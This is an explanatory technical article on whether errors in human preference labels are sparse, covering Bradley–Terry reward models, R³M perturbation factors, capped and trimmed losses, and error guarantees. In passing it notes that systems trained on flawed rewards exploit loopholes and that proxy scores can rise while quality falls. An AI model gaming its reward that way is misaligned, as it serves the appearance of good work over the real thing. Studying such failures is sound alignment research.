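# Are errors in human preference labels sparse? The assumption in robust reward learning and the evidence for it

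## Preference labels, reward models and what counts as a corrupted label

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior instead of a reward function that an engineer writes in advance. It grew out of preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011, and became widely known through language models such as ChatGPT. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that RLHF is appealing because success is hard to define formally in many tasks, and systems trained on a badly specified reward tend to exploit its loopholes. In the methods it surveys, human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective, so nothing else in the training data can show that a judgment was mistaken.

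Feedback usually comes as preference labels, each recording which of two responses to the same prompt an annotator chose. Some labels are wrong, and one family of methods for limiting the damage assumes that only a few are. R³M, a leading example, fits one extra parameter per label to account for a possible error. Whether wrong labels are rare in real data depends first on what counts as wrong.

### From two responses to a score

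*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, a method that many later projects adapted. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of K responses yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, so nine responses give 36 labels, and a contractor who misreads the prompt can get many of them wrong at once. The instructions asked contractors to infer what the user wanted and to skip prompts where the task was very unclear.

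Other projects show annotators two responses and ask how strongly they prefer one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes five-point scales with a tie in the middle and eight-point scales that don't allow ties. Developers commonly reduce these answers to a binary choice before training, so "slightly better" and "far better" become the same label. Both responses may contain errors, and the label records only which one the annotator preferred.

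A reward model turns these choices into scores. It is typically a language model whose output layer has given way to one that produces a single number, the reward r(x, y) for response y to prompt x. The link between rewards and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, goes back to work by Zermelo in 1929 and by Bradley and Terry in 1952. For two responses A and B:

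$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the two rewards are equal. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change them.

Training then looks for the parameters θ that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. This is ordinary maximum likelihood, and it amounts to minimizing the average, over all labels, of

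$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. The difference inside the brackets is the reward gap. A label costs about 0.05 when the gap is 3, 0.69 when it is zero and 3.05 when it is −3. The slope of the loss matters more than its height. Each label pushes its own gap upward with a force of 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.95 at a gap of −3. So a label that contradicts a confident reward model pulls about twenty times harder than one that agrees with it, and a few wrong labels on clear-cut pairs can have an influence out of proportion to their number.

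The trained reward model then takes the place of the annotators. The language model writes responses to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model toward higher scores. The score is only a proxy for quality, and with enough optimization it keeps rising while quality falls, so developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model, but it uses the same loss with an implicit reward, so it is just as exposed to bad labels.

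### Disagreement without corruption

Under the Bradley–Terry model, some labels favor the worse response even if every annotator behaves exactly as the model describes. If the true reward gap between two responses is 0.2, the probability of preferring the better one is σ(0.2), or about 0.55, so about 45% of labels will favor the worse one. With a gap of 3, about 5% will.

Those contrary labels carry information. Suppose 100 annotators compare one pair and split 55 to 45. The loss on that pair is smallest when σ(gap) equals 0.55, which gives a fitted gap of about 0.2, close to a tie. "Cleaning" the data by reversing the 45 minority labels would make the labels unanimous, and the fitted gap would grow without limit unless something else in the training constrained it.

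A large share of the labels in a dataset can be wrong in the everyday sense without any of them being corrupted. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry formula, so none was corrupted. Yet 33.6% of them differed from the labels that a noiseless judge would have given.

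A corrupted label, as the term will be used from here on, is one that the Bradley–Terry model with the true reward did not produce. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, separate the two things neatly by splitting annotation into stages. The annotator first draws a label from the Bradley–Terry model. Then something external, such as a distraction or a person tampering with the records, reverses it with probability ε. If p is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to the label on record, the probability of seeing that label becomes

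$$(1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\,(1-p)$$

Under this formula, a label against the better response is decent evidence of corruption when the gap is large, but almost none when the gap is small. If 5% of 1,000 labels flip on pairs with a gap of 0.2, the number against the better response rises from 450 to 455, and only about 6% of those 455 are corrupted. About 22 of the 50 flipped labels now favor the better response, because they had gone against it by chance before the flip. With the same flip rate on 1,000 labels with a gap of 3, the number against the better response roughly doubles, from 47 to 93, and about half of the 93 are corrupted.

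Whether a wrong label counts as chance or corruption also depends on the scale of the reward. Researchers who simulate annotators often divide the reward gap by a "temperature" to make labels noisier. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that doubling the temperature is the same as halving every gap. If annotators labeled a pair correctly 90% of the time, doubling the temperature lowers that to 75%. This noise shrinks the fitted rewards but doesn't change their order. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a robotics paper, contrasts a labeler who is noisy on close comparisons with one whose labels flip at random on easy and hard pairs alike, which injects "labels that no reward function can explain". If 10% of labels flip this way, the worse response wins at least 10% of comparisons on average, however large the reward gap.

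The literature does not use "corrupted label" consistently. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024), which introduced R³M, defines an uncorrupted label as a Bradley–Terry draw. Yet one of the noise types in its experiments consists of Bradley–Terry draws at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, and there it counts labels that go against the true reward as corrupted. At temperature 1, such a dataset has no corruption by the paper's own definition. Comparing noise rates across papers therefore requires checking which definition each one uses.

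A deeper problem is the model's assumption that everybody shares one true reward. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) cites evidence that disagreement in preference data often reflects underspecified tasks, response style or refusals rather than annotator error. If half the annotators always prefer the short answer and half always prefer the long one, single labels look the same as if everyone had tossed a coin. The fitted gap is zero in both cases, nobody has made a mistake, and only repeated labels can distinguish the two. Preferences can also be cyclic, with A usually beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Fang and colleagues note that no set of scores reproduces those probabilities. The definition of corruption then fails because there is no true reward to compare labels against.

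### Four descriptions of label noise

Subject to those reservations, researchers describe corruption in four main ways. To see how they differ, suppose that a dataset has 100,000 labels, and that 20,000 of its pairs are ambiguous (the true gap is near zero or people are close to evenly split) and the other 80,000 are clear.

Sparse corruption means that the corrupted share of labels shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows. Bukharin and colleagues express this as a number of outliers that grows sublinearly with the sample size. If that number grew as the square root of the number of labels, about 316 of the 100,000 labels would be corrupted. Under constant-fraction contamination, the share stays the same as the dataset grows, so at 5%, 5,000 of the 100,000 would be corrupted. Under either definition, the corrupted labels can fall anywhere in the dataset, including where an adversary chooses.

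Uniform flip noise reverses each label with the same probability. At 5% it also corrupts about 5,000 labels, about 1,000 on ambiguous pairs and 4,000 on clear ones, in proportion to the number of pairs of each kind. Under instance-dependent noise, the probability varies from pair to pair. If it is 20% on ambiguous pairs and 1.25% on clear ones, the total is still about 5,000, but about 4,000 are on ambiguous pairs and 1,000 on clear ones.

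| Type of noise | Corrupted among 100,000 labels | Corrupted among 1,000,000 labels | Where they fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse corruption (square-root growth) | 316 | 1,000 | Anywhere |
| Constant-fraction contamination (5%) | 5,000 | 50,000 | Anywhere |
| Uniform flip noise (5%) | About 5,000 | About 50,000 | One fifth on ambiguous pairs |
| Instance-dependent noise (20% and 1.25%) | About 5,000 | About 50,000 | Four fifths on ambiguous pairs |

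The second column alone is not enough to determine whether corruption is sparse. Sparsity in this sense concerns how the number of corrupted labels grows with the dataset, which cannot be determined from a single dataset. If 1% of one dataset is corrupted, that is consistent with both a sparse process and a constant error rate of 1%. The practical question is whether the next million labels, collected in the same way, would contain errors at the same rate. When annotators, instructions and prompts stay the same, there is little reason to expect a different rate.

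The case for instance-dependent errors rests mostly on plausibility so far. Xu and colleagues call the assumption that errors are unrelated to content ungrounded, and they estimate each pair's flip probability from the responses' length, their predictability under a language model, and that model's implicit rewards for them. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes preference noise as typically instance-dependent because complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the Bradley–Terry model predicts more disagreement on ambiguous pairs even when no label is corrupted.

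### Rare errors and hard pairs

"Few labels are wrong" is a claim about a count. "Wrong labels fall on hard pairs" is a claim about location. Either can hold without the other, so there are four combinations:

| | Mostly on ambiguous pairs | Spread evenly, or mostly on clear pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Few corrupted labels (say 300) | One tired annotator who slips on close calls | A saboteur who reverses the most obvious choices |
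| Many corrupted labels (say 8,000) | A whole workforce that picks the longer response when in doubt | An interface fault that swaps the two buttons in 8% of sessions |

Simulated label errors vary in both number and placement. The "irrational" noise of Bukharin and colleagues flips the labels of pairs with the largest true reward gaps, so the errors fall on easy pairs. They are also rare, because their number grows sublinearly with the number of pairs. The randomly mistaken labeler in *Residual Reward Models* flips 10% or 15% of labels, regardless of how easy the pair is. The sparse-outlier assumption limits only the number of errors, so an audit that found errors concentrated on ambiguous pairs would not contradict it if the errors were few.

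How much harm label errors do depends on which pairs they affect. Suppose 20% of labels flip. For pairs with a true reward gap of 0.2, the gap that best fits the resulting labels is 0.12, a small change in absolute terms. For pairs with a true gap of 3, it is 1.2. The better response still scores higher in both cases, but the reward model's predictions become much less confident on the pairs that should be easiest to judge.

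### One label and no answer key

These distinctions are hard to test because, for most preference data, nobody can look at a label and tell whether it was corrupted. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that a single contractor labeled most comparisons because of cost. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes one source dataset in which most comparisons also had a single labeler. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that few datasets keep several annotators' separate labels for each pair. Of the well-known collections it cites, PRISM never shows the same item to two people, and HelpSteer2 publishes only aggregated scores. *ResponseRank* (2025) used a dataset with four annotations per comparison but kept one at random to imitate typical data collection.

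There is also usually no verified answer to compare a label with. A mathematics problem may have one, but a request for a poem or for advice on a difficult conversation does not, and a single choice between two responses cannot show how often other people would have made the same choice. If 5% of labels are flipped, a label that favors the response with the lower true reward has about a one-half chance of being corrupted when the true gap in reward is 3, and about a 6% chance when the gap is 0.2. Telling these cases apart requires knowing the true gap, which is usually estimated with a reward model trained on the same labels, including the corrupted ones.

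## How reward learning with sparse outliers works

Sparse-outlier methods estimate the rewards and the label errors together. They give each label its own correction term, which can absorb a mistake so that the reward model doesn't have to fit it, and they penalize nonzero terms. If few labels are wrong, most of the terms should stay at zero. Statisticians first developed this idea for measurements that included some bad readings. Researchers then applied it to ranking and text classification, and later to language models.

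### From bad readings to wrong comparisons

Linear regression predicts a measurement $y_i$ from known features $x_i$. Ordinary least squares chooses the coefficients β that minimize the sum of squared residuals, the differences between the measurements and the predictions, so one wild reading can drag the whole fit toward itself. She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, gave each data point an extra parameter $\gamma_i$:

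$$y_i = x_i^\top \beta + \gamma_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\varepsilon_i$ is ordinary noise, and a nonzero $\gamma_i$ marks point i as an outlier. The model has more parameters than data points, and it could fit the data perfectly by setting β to zero and every $\gamma_i$ equal to $y_i$. She and Owen therefore required most of the $\gamma_i$ to be zero, reasoning that "outliers should not be the norm". They cite a 1986 estimate that routine datasets contain about 1–10% outliers, or more. They credit the same model to earlier work from 2006 and 2007, and *Challenges of cellwise outliers* (2023) traces the idea back to Sardy and colleagues in 2001.

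The usual way to keep most of the parameters at zero is an L1 penalty, which adds $\lambda|\gamma_i|$ to the squared error for each point. For a given β, the best $\gamma_i$ is zero if the residual is no larger than λ, and otherwise it is the residual shrunk by λ. With λ at 2, a reading 10 above its prediction gets a $\gamma_i$ of 8, leaving a residual of 2. Substituting the best $\gamma_i$ into the objective gives a loss that is quadratic for residuals up to λ and linear beyond that. Peter Huber proposed this loss for robust regression in 1964, so the model with one extra parameter per point yields exactly the same β as Huber regression.

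She and Owen found that this version doesn't work well. They tested it on an artificial dataset of 75 points that statisticians use as a test case, in which the first ten points are outliers. The L1 method flagged four good points and none of the outliers, and no choice of λ fixed this. It failed because even a small residual on a point with extreme feature values strongly affects the coefficients. Hard thresholding found all ten outliers and flagged no good points. It sets $\gamma_i$ to the whole residual once the residual exceeds λ (10 in the example above, where the L1 penalty gives 8), which entirely removes the outlier's effect on the coefficients. But it also makes the problem non-convex, so the answer can depend on the starting point, and She and Owen generally start from a preliminary robust fit.

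In that work, outliers could be fairly common and still count as "sparse". In simulations with 1,000 points, where 200 were outliers and none had extreme features, the tuned hard-thresholding method missed only 0.4% of the outliers.

In *Robust Statistical Ranking*, Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014) applied the L1 version to pairwise comparisons. Their method, Huber-LASSO, builds on HodgeRank, which uses least squares to turn comparisons into scores. In their model, a rater's recorded preference between items i and j is the difference between their scores, plus noise, plus an outlier term that is zero for most comparisons. They describe outliers as "rare events" and attribute them to online raters who answer carelessly or dishonestly, or who get impatient during a long session and start choosing at random.

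Outliers in a ranking show up as cycles, which no set of scores can reproduce. At least one comparison in a cycle must be noise or a mistake, and comparisons with other items help identify which. Huber-LASSO looks for a small set of outlier terms that accounts for the cyclic part of the data. This works best when the comparisons overlap heavily, as they did in one of the paper's datasets. In that dataset, 209 people made 38,400 comparisons of distorted videos, and each pair came up 32 times. In a simulation with 16 items and 1,000 comparisons, 30% of them reversed at random, the method ranked a reversed comparison as more suspicious than a correct one about 98% of the time. This rate fell to 78% when 45% of the comparisons were reversed, and to chance when half were.

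Comparisons in preference data for language models overlap much less. When annotators see two new responses to each prompt, no response appears in a second comparison. Labels derived from a single ranking, such as OpenAI's, reuse responses but can never form a cycle. The only way to check a label is through the reward model's ability to generalize from similar prompts and responses.

λ was already hard to tune on the video data. Researchers usually choose it by cross-validation, which holds out some data and tests the fit on it. But each comparison has its own outlier term, which can't be estimated from the remaining data when that comparison is held out. Xu, Xiong and colleagues devised a way around this and report that it could still fail when outliers were numerous and small.

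Preference labels are choices rather than measurements, so the last step before applying the method to reward models was to adapt it to binary labels. In *Robust Logistic Regression using Shift Parameters*, Tibshirani (2013) added a shift parameter for each example, changing the modeled probability that an example is positive from $\sigma(\theta^\top x_i)$ to $\sigma(\theta^\top x_i + \gamma_i)$. The shift can move a mislabeled example's predicted probability toward its given label. An L1 penalty on the shifts reflects the assumption that "most examples are correctly labelled". The penalty's weight λ determines how many labels the model treats as suspect, so an analyst who thinks that at most 15% are wrong can rule out any λ that flags more.

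That belief seems inconsistent with one of the report's motivating examples, a text dataset in which manual inspection had found a false-positive rate of 31%. The test results were also mixed. In a set of 62 tissue samples, biological evidence cast doubt on nine labels, and the method flagged seven of those nine and no others. In a simulation that flipped 30% of negative labels at random, the method raised accuracy only from 79.6% to 81.1%, while a model with a single flip probability for each class reached 87.1%. When the flipped labels all lay in one region far from the boundary between the classes, the method did slightly better than the flip-probability model, with 91.7% against 91.2%.

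Shift parameters helped less when the examples, and so the errors, clustered near the decision boundary. Tibshirani's explanation is that logistic regression already tolerates errors there, so the method helps most when many of the mislabeled examples are not near the boundary. For preference labels, the boundary is a reward gap of zero, so this family of methods would help least if real errors are concentrated on ambiguous pairs.

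### R³M step by step

Bukharin and colleagues put the same kind of parameter, the perturbation factor δ, into the Bradley–Terry model. Write $g_i$ for the current reward gap of label i. The probability of the recorded label becomes

$$P_i = \sigma(g_i + \delta_i)$$

When δ is zero, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. A positive δ makes the recorded label more probable than the rewards alone would. For example, if the reward gap is −3, the recorded label has a probability of about 0.05, and a δ of 3.85 raises it to 0.7. The paper treats the true perturbations as fixed numbers that can take any pattern, including one that an adversary chose. It assumes that most are zero because annotators' biases and mistakes "only happen to a fraction of the preference data".

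That reason, like the earlier ones, is an argument that errors are a minority. Bukharin and colleagues list untrained annotators, unclear contexts and malice as sources of corruption. These explain why errors exist but don't limit how many there are. The error guarantee for R³M requires the share of errors to shrink as the dataset grows, and none of the four papers' reasons implies that it does. The algorithm itself runs the same way whatever the share is.

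For each label, R³M minimizes

$$\ell_i = -\log \sigma(g_i + \delta_i) + \lambda\,|\delta_i|$$

The first term is the usual loss with δ added to the gap, and the second is the L1 penalty. A small λ penalizes corrections lightly and a large λ penalizes them heavily. The paper also gives an objective for the whole dataset, which averages the first term over n labels but does not divide the penalty by n, so its λ is n times smaller than the λ in the per-label loss. The λ values reported for the paper's experiments, between 0.1 and 0.9, are per-label values, and λ has that meaning here.

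Training alternates between two steps. In the first, the reward model stays fixed, and R³M finds the best δ for each label in the current batch. A negative δ can never be best, because it would make the recorded label less probable and incur a penalty as well. For positive δ, the slope of the loss is zero when

$$\sigma(g_i + \delta_i) = 1 - \lambda$$

Solving for δ, and replacing any negative answer with zero, gives the update in closed form:

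$$\delta_i = \max\left\{\log\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda} - 1\right) - g_i,\; 0\right\}$$

R³M therefore increases the gap of any label whose fitted probability is below 1 − λ, by just enough to raise that probability to 1 − λ, and leaves all other gaps unchanged. Equivalently, it adds a correction when a label's gap is below log(1/λ − 1). This threshold is 0.85 for λ = 0.3, zero for λ = 0.5, and negative for larger values. It falls without limit as λ approaches 1. When λ is 1 or more, no label gets a correction, so R³M reduces to ordinary maximum likelihood.

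The second step holds δ fixed and updates the reward model's parameters with one ordinary gradient step on the loss. Both steps then repeat on the next batch. Because the best δ depends only on the current gap, the method doesn't need to store a δ for each label between batches, and the extra computation is negligible.

The DPO version replaces the reward gap with DPO's implicit one. Each response has a log-ratio, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the starting model. The gap is the chosen response's log-ratio minus the rejected response's, multiplied by DPO's tuning parameter β. The correction δ and the penalty enter as before. The two models are identical when training begins, so every gap starts at zero. If λ is 0.3, every label in the dataset gets a correction of 0.85 at the start. If λ is 0.75, the threshold is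 −1.10 and no label gets a correction at the start. With β at 0.1, a pair reaches that threshold only when the rejected response's log-ratio exceeds the chosen response's by 11.

### A cap on each label's pull

R³M changes the force with which a label pushes its own gap upward from 1 − σ(g) to 1 − σ(g + δ). If the gap is at or above the threshold, δ is zero and the force is unchanged. Below the threshold, the update makes σ(g + δ) equal to 1 − λ, so the force is exactly λ. Both cases fit into one expression:

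$$\text{force} = \min\{\,1-\sigma(g),\ \lambda\,\}$$

R³M is thus ordinary reward-model training with each label's pull on its gap capped at λ. Substituting the best δ into the loss shows the same thing. With t for the threshold, the loss is

$$\ell(g) = \begin{cases} -\log \sigma(g) & \text{if } g \ge t \\ -\log(1-\lambda) + \lambda\,(t - g) & \text{if } g < t \end{cases}$$

which follows the usual curve down to t and continues as a straight line with slope −λ. This is Huber's construction again, applied to the logistic loss in place of the squared one. Anyone could minimize it directly, without mentioning perturbation factors, and the gradient steps would be identical.

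For λ = 0.3, the numbers come out as follows:

| Reward gap | δ | Pull under R³M | Pull under ordinary maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| −3 | 3.85 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

At a gap of 3, a contradicting label has twenty times the influence of an agreeing one without the cap. The cap reduces this to about six times, which helps when a few labels on clear-cut pairs are wrong.

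The cap limits only the pull on the gap. Each parameter of the reward model changes by that pull multiplied by the gap's sensitivity to the parameter. If the gap for a pair of unusual responses is very sensitive to the parameters, that pair can still change them a lot, much as points with extreme features did in She and Owen's test.

### Close calls and the choice of λ

When λ is below one half, the threshold is positive, and R³M flags correct labels along with wrong ones. Suppose a pair has a gap of 0.2 and λ = 0.3. A label for the better response (gap +0.2) gets a perturbation factor δ of 0.65, and a label for the worse response (gap −0.2) gets 1.05. Both factors are nonzero, though neither label is necessarily corrupted. If many pairs are ambiguous, many factors will be nonzero even if every annotator followed the Bradley–Terry model.

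In the paper's robotics experiments, Bukharin and colleagues tuned λ separately for each task and type of noise. They chose a value below one half in 15 of the 27 settings, including seven where they chose 0.1. At 0.1 the threshold is 2.2, so R³M flags any label that the reward model assigns a probability below 90%. For language models, they searched only between 0.65 and 0.85. This range puts the threshold between −0.6 and −1.7, so R³M flags only labels that clearly contradict the rewards.

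A label that contradicts the reward model is not necessarily corrupted. On pairs with a true reward gap of 1.5, about 18% of uncorrupted labels favor the worse response by chance, and even a perfectly accurate reward model would flag them at λ = 0.75. The number of nonzero factors therefore depends on λ and the number of close pairs in the dataset, as well as the number of corrupted labels.

The cap also changes the rewards that come out. Suppose that one pair had a very large number of labels and that the reward model could fit its gap freely. The fitted gap is the point where the pulls from the two sides balance. If a fraction p of the labels favors the better response, the balance under R³M, whenever the minority's pull is at the cap, is

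$$p\,\big(1-\sigma(g)\big) = (1-p)\,\lambda$$

With the labels split 55 to 45 and λ = 0.3, this gives a gap of 1.12, where ordinary maximum likelihood gives 0.20. A 51–49 split still gives 0.90. In fact any majority, however slim, produces a gap larger than the threshold of 0.85. The same calculation for other cases shows what the cap repairs and what it distorts:

| Labels on the pair | Ordinary maximum likelihood | R³M, λ = 0.3 | R³M, λ = 0.75 |
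|---|---|---|---|
| True gap 0.2, no corruption | 0.20 | 1.12 | 0.20 |
| True gap 0.2, 20% flipped | 0.12 | 1.01 | 0.12 |
| True gap 3, no corruption | 3.00 | 4.19 | 3.25 |
| True gap 3, 20% flipped | 1.22 | 2.33 | 1.25 |

On the clear pair with flipped labels, λ = 0.3 recovers much of the gap that the flips had hidden. On the ambiguous pair, it turns near-indifference into a definite preference, with or without corruption. Setting λ = 0.75 leaves the ambiguous pair unchanged but barely helps the clear one. A real reward model uses the same parameters for all pairs, so it can't fit each gap freely, and the distortion may be milder in practice. Its direction still matters because the language model will later be optimized against these gaps.

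Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2020) had already established the general version of this point in *Can Gradient Clipping Mitigate Label Noise?* They studied losses whose slope is capped. Their main example, a capped logistic loss, is the same function as R³M's loss, with the cap in place of λ. They proved that such a loss still identifies the more probable label at any cap. For the loss to support probability estimates as well, the cap must be at least the slope at zero, which is one half for the logistic loss.

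### Wrong labels that keep pulling

A capped label has influence λ on the fit, however strongly the rewards contradict it. If λ is 0.3, the label's influence is 0.3 whether the reward gap is −3 or −30. R³M therefore reduces the influence of a very wrong label but never removes it, and enough such labels can still change the fitted rewards.

Menon and colleagues studied whether gradient clipping, a common technique in training deep networks that caps the size of each update, protects against wrong labels. They proved that in general it doesn't, even though it keeps any single example from having an outsized effect. For any cap, there is a dataset that a linear classifier could separate perfectly, but on which uniform flip noise makes the best linear classifier under the capped loss no better than random guessing. The proof adapts a 2010 result by Long and Servedio and relies on the loss being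 convex. The capped loss keeps rising in a straight line, so the loss from wrongly labeled examples far from the decision boundary can grow without limit.

It is uncertain how much this matters for reward models. The proof uses a worst-case dataset constructed for linear models, and Menon and colleagues say that nonlinear models on more benign data are unlikely to fail so badly. The sparse-outlier assumption also rules out uniform flip noise. Still, the theorem shows that the cap alone can't guarantee robustness when errors aren't rare.

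Their experiments with image classifiers support the same conclusion. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, they corrupted 40% of the training labels. Test accuracy was 61.4% with the standard loss and 56.7% with gradient clipping. At 60% corruption, accuracy was slightly higher with clipping (44.2%) than with the standard loss (40.6%). These experiments are only indirect evidence about R³M, because they clipped the combined gradient of a whole batch, whereas R³M caps each label separately.

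Menon and colleagues' remedy is to move the cap. The logistic loss converts a score to a probability and then takes the negative logarithm, and they cap only the slope of the logarithm. The loss then levels off for labels that the model strongly contradicts instead of rising forever. With their cap τ set to 2, the pull becomes 2σ(g)(1 − σ(g)) for negative gaps, which is 0.50 at a gap of zero and 0.09 at −3. On CIFAR-10 with 40% corruption, this loss reached 83.6%.

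Statisticians call an estimator redescending if a point's influence falls toward zero as the point becomes more extreme. Hard thresholding has this property, but the L1 penalty does not. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to preference training with Hölder-DPO. Of the DPO losses the paper compares, only Hölder-DPO limits the influence of flipped labels in this way.

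Fading influence also weakens correct labels that contradict a mistaken reward model, and those are the labels that could correct the mistake. Suppose the reward model has wrongly learned to prefer long answers by a wide margin. A correct label for a short answer at a gap of −3 then has an influence of 0.09 under the leveled-off loss, 0.30 under R³M with λ = 0.3, and 0.95 under ordinary training. Success therefore depends on the fit being roughly right before the influence starts to fade.

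### Dropping a fixed share of labels

Trimmed likelihood removes suspicious labels from the fit. In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Nika and colleagues (2024) assume that an attacker has altered at most a fraction ε of the data. They look for the reward parameters and the subset containing 1 − ε of the labels that together give the highest likelihood.

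Searching all subsets is infeasible, so the algorithm alternates between selecting labels and fitting the reward model, as R³M does. It starts with all reward parameters at zero. In each round, it keeps the (1 − ε)N labels, out of N, that are most probable under the current parameters, then refits the reward model to them. A label dropped in one round can return in a later one. The algorithm stops when refitting improves the likelihood by no more than a small tolerance. This procedure is meant for corrupted labels. If the attacker may also have altered the features that describe the responses, Mandal and colleagues first rescale the features and filter out extreme ones.

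Trimming is closely related to using perturbation factors and can be reproduced by changing the penalty on δ. The L1 penalty grows in proportion to the size of δ. If any nonzero δ instead incurs a fixed penalty c, then for a label whose ordinary loss exceeds c, the best choice is to make δ as large as possible. This drives the label's loss and its influence on the fit to zero, which in effect removes it from the dataset. *Exploring Outliers in Crowdsourced Ranking for QoE* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2017) proves the corresponding result for least-squares ranking, that penalizing the number of nonzero outlier terms gives the same scores as dropping a fixed number K of comparisons. The paper moves away from the L1 penalty because that penalty biases the scores. Finding the exact optimum is intractable in the worst case, but the paper's simple alternating algorithms performed about as well as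 Huber-LASSO and ran up to 90 times faster when given the number of outliers in advance.

Nobody knows that number for preference labels, and the choice of ε matters because trimming removes a fraction ε of the labels whether or not they are corrupted. Among 1,000 uncorrupted labels on pairs with a true gap of 3, about 47 favor the worse response. If the reward model scores the better response higher, trimming with ε at 5% discards 50 labels, including all 47 of those, and the remaining 950 all favor the better response. The fitted gap would then grow until some other constraint stopped it. R³M with λ = 0.3 also inflates the gap, but only from 3 to 4.19.

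Both methods also act first on labels that contradict a large reward gap, because those labels have the lowest fitted probability. A wrong label on an ambiguous pair has a fitted probability near one half, so trimming usually keeps it. R³M with λ above one half does not flag it either. With a smaller λ, R³M flags it along with the correct labels on similarly ambiguous pairs and gives them all the same influence on the fitted reward.

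## The error guarantees that sparsity gives

Bukharin and colleagues support R³M with a theorem about sparse corruption, which they summarize as showing that the learned reward can be as accurate as it would be without outliers. However, R³M makes no corrections at the value of λ used in the theorem, so the guarantee is about ordinary maximum likelihood. Other researchers have bounded the damage from a fixed share of corrupted labels. In that setting too, ordinary training does as well as the robust methods when only the labels are wrong.

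### The theorem behind R³M

The theorem covers a finite table of |S| prompts with |A| possible responses to each. The reward model stores a separate number for each of the |S||A| combinations and doesn't generalize from one to another. There are three main assumptions:

- At most s of the n labels have a nonzero true perturbation δ*, and no perturbation is larger in size than a constant C.
- The true rewards sum to zero, and their squares sum to at most a constant B.
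- The penalty weight λ is 1/n, in the whole-dataset objective that doesn't divide the penalty by n.

Write $g_i^*$ for the true reward gap of label i and $\hat g_i$ for the fitted one. With high probability,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat g_i-g_i^*)^2+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\hat\delta_i-\delta_i^*)^2\;\le\;\frac{4}{\gamma^2}\left(\frac{4s}{n}+\frac{C_0|S||A|}{n}\right)$$

where $C_0$ is an unspecified constant and

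$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{-(\sqrt2 B+C)}+e^{\sqrt2 B+C}}$$

The left side is the average squared error in the reward gaps plus the average squared error in the perturbation factors, both taken over the training pairs only. The number γ is the slope of the logistic function at the most extreme value the assumptions allow. The bound grows as γ shrinks, because where the curve is nearly flat, a large change in the gap barely changes the label probabilities, and the labels carry little information about the gap.

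On the right, |S||A|/n is the sampling term, which is present even when every label is clean because estimating more rewards takes more data. The corruption term is s/n. If s is no larger than |S||A|, the corruption term is at most of the same order as the sampling term, so the error shrinks as fast as it would with clean data.

For example, suppose the table holds 10,000 rewards. Leaving out the constants, the two terms are:

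| | 1 million labels | 100 million labels | 10 billion labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling term | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Corruption term, 10,000 corrupted labels | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Corruption term, square-root growth | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Corruption term, 1% of labels corrupted | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If the number of corrupted labels grows sublinearly with the total, the error eventually goes to zero, but not necessarily at the clean-data rate. With square-root growth, the corruption term exceeds the sampling term after 100 million labels, and from then on the error shrinks more slowly than it would with clean data.

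A table describes language-model data poorly, because if each of n prompts comes with two new responses, there are at least 2n rewards to estimate and the sampling term never shrinks. Bukharin and colleagues remark that their result extends to rewards that are linear in a set of features, with the number of features replacing |S||A|. With 4,096 features and 170,000 labels, up to 4,096 corrupted labels (2.4%) would not change the rate. With 1.7 million labels, the limit would still be 4,096, or 0.24%.

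### Why a fixed share leaves a permanent error

The corruption term stays at 0.01 in the last row of the table no matter how much data is collected. This upper bound doesn't prove that the error is unavoidable, but a simple example does. Suppose an adversary may have altered up to 5% of the labels on a pair, and a million labels split 55 to 45. If all the labels are clean, the reward gap is about 0.20. But the adversary could also have started from an even split, with a gap of zero, or from a 60–40 split, with a gap of 0.41. Another million labels would give a more precise estimate of the 55–45 split, but wouldn't show which of the three original splits was the real one. Whatever gap a method reports, it is wrong by at least 0.2 in one of these cases.

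The ambiguity is worse on pairs with a clear preference. A 95–5 split corresponds to a gap of 2.9, but the original split could have been 90–10, with a gap of 2.2, or unanimous, which no finite gap can match. The logistic curve flattens at large gaps, which is also why γ is small.

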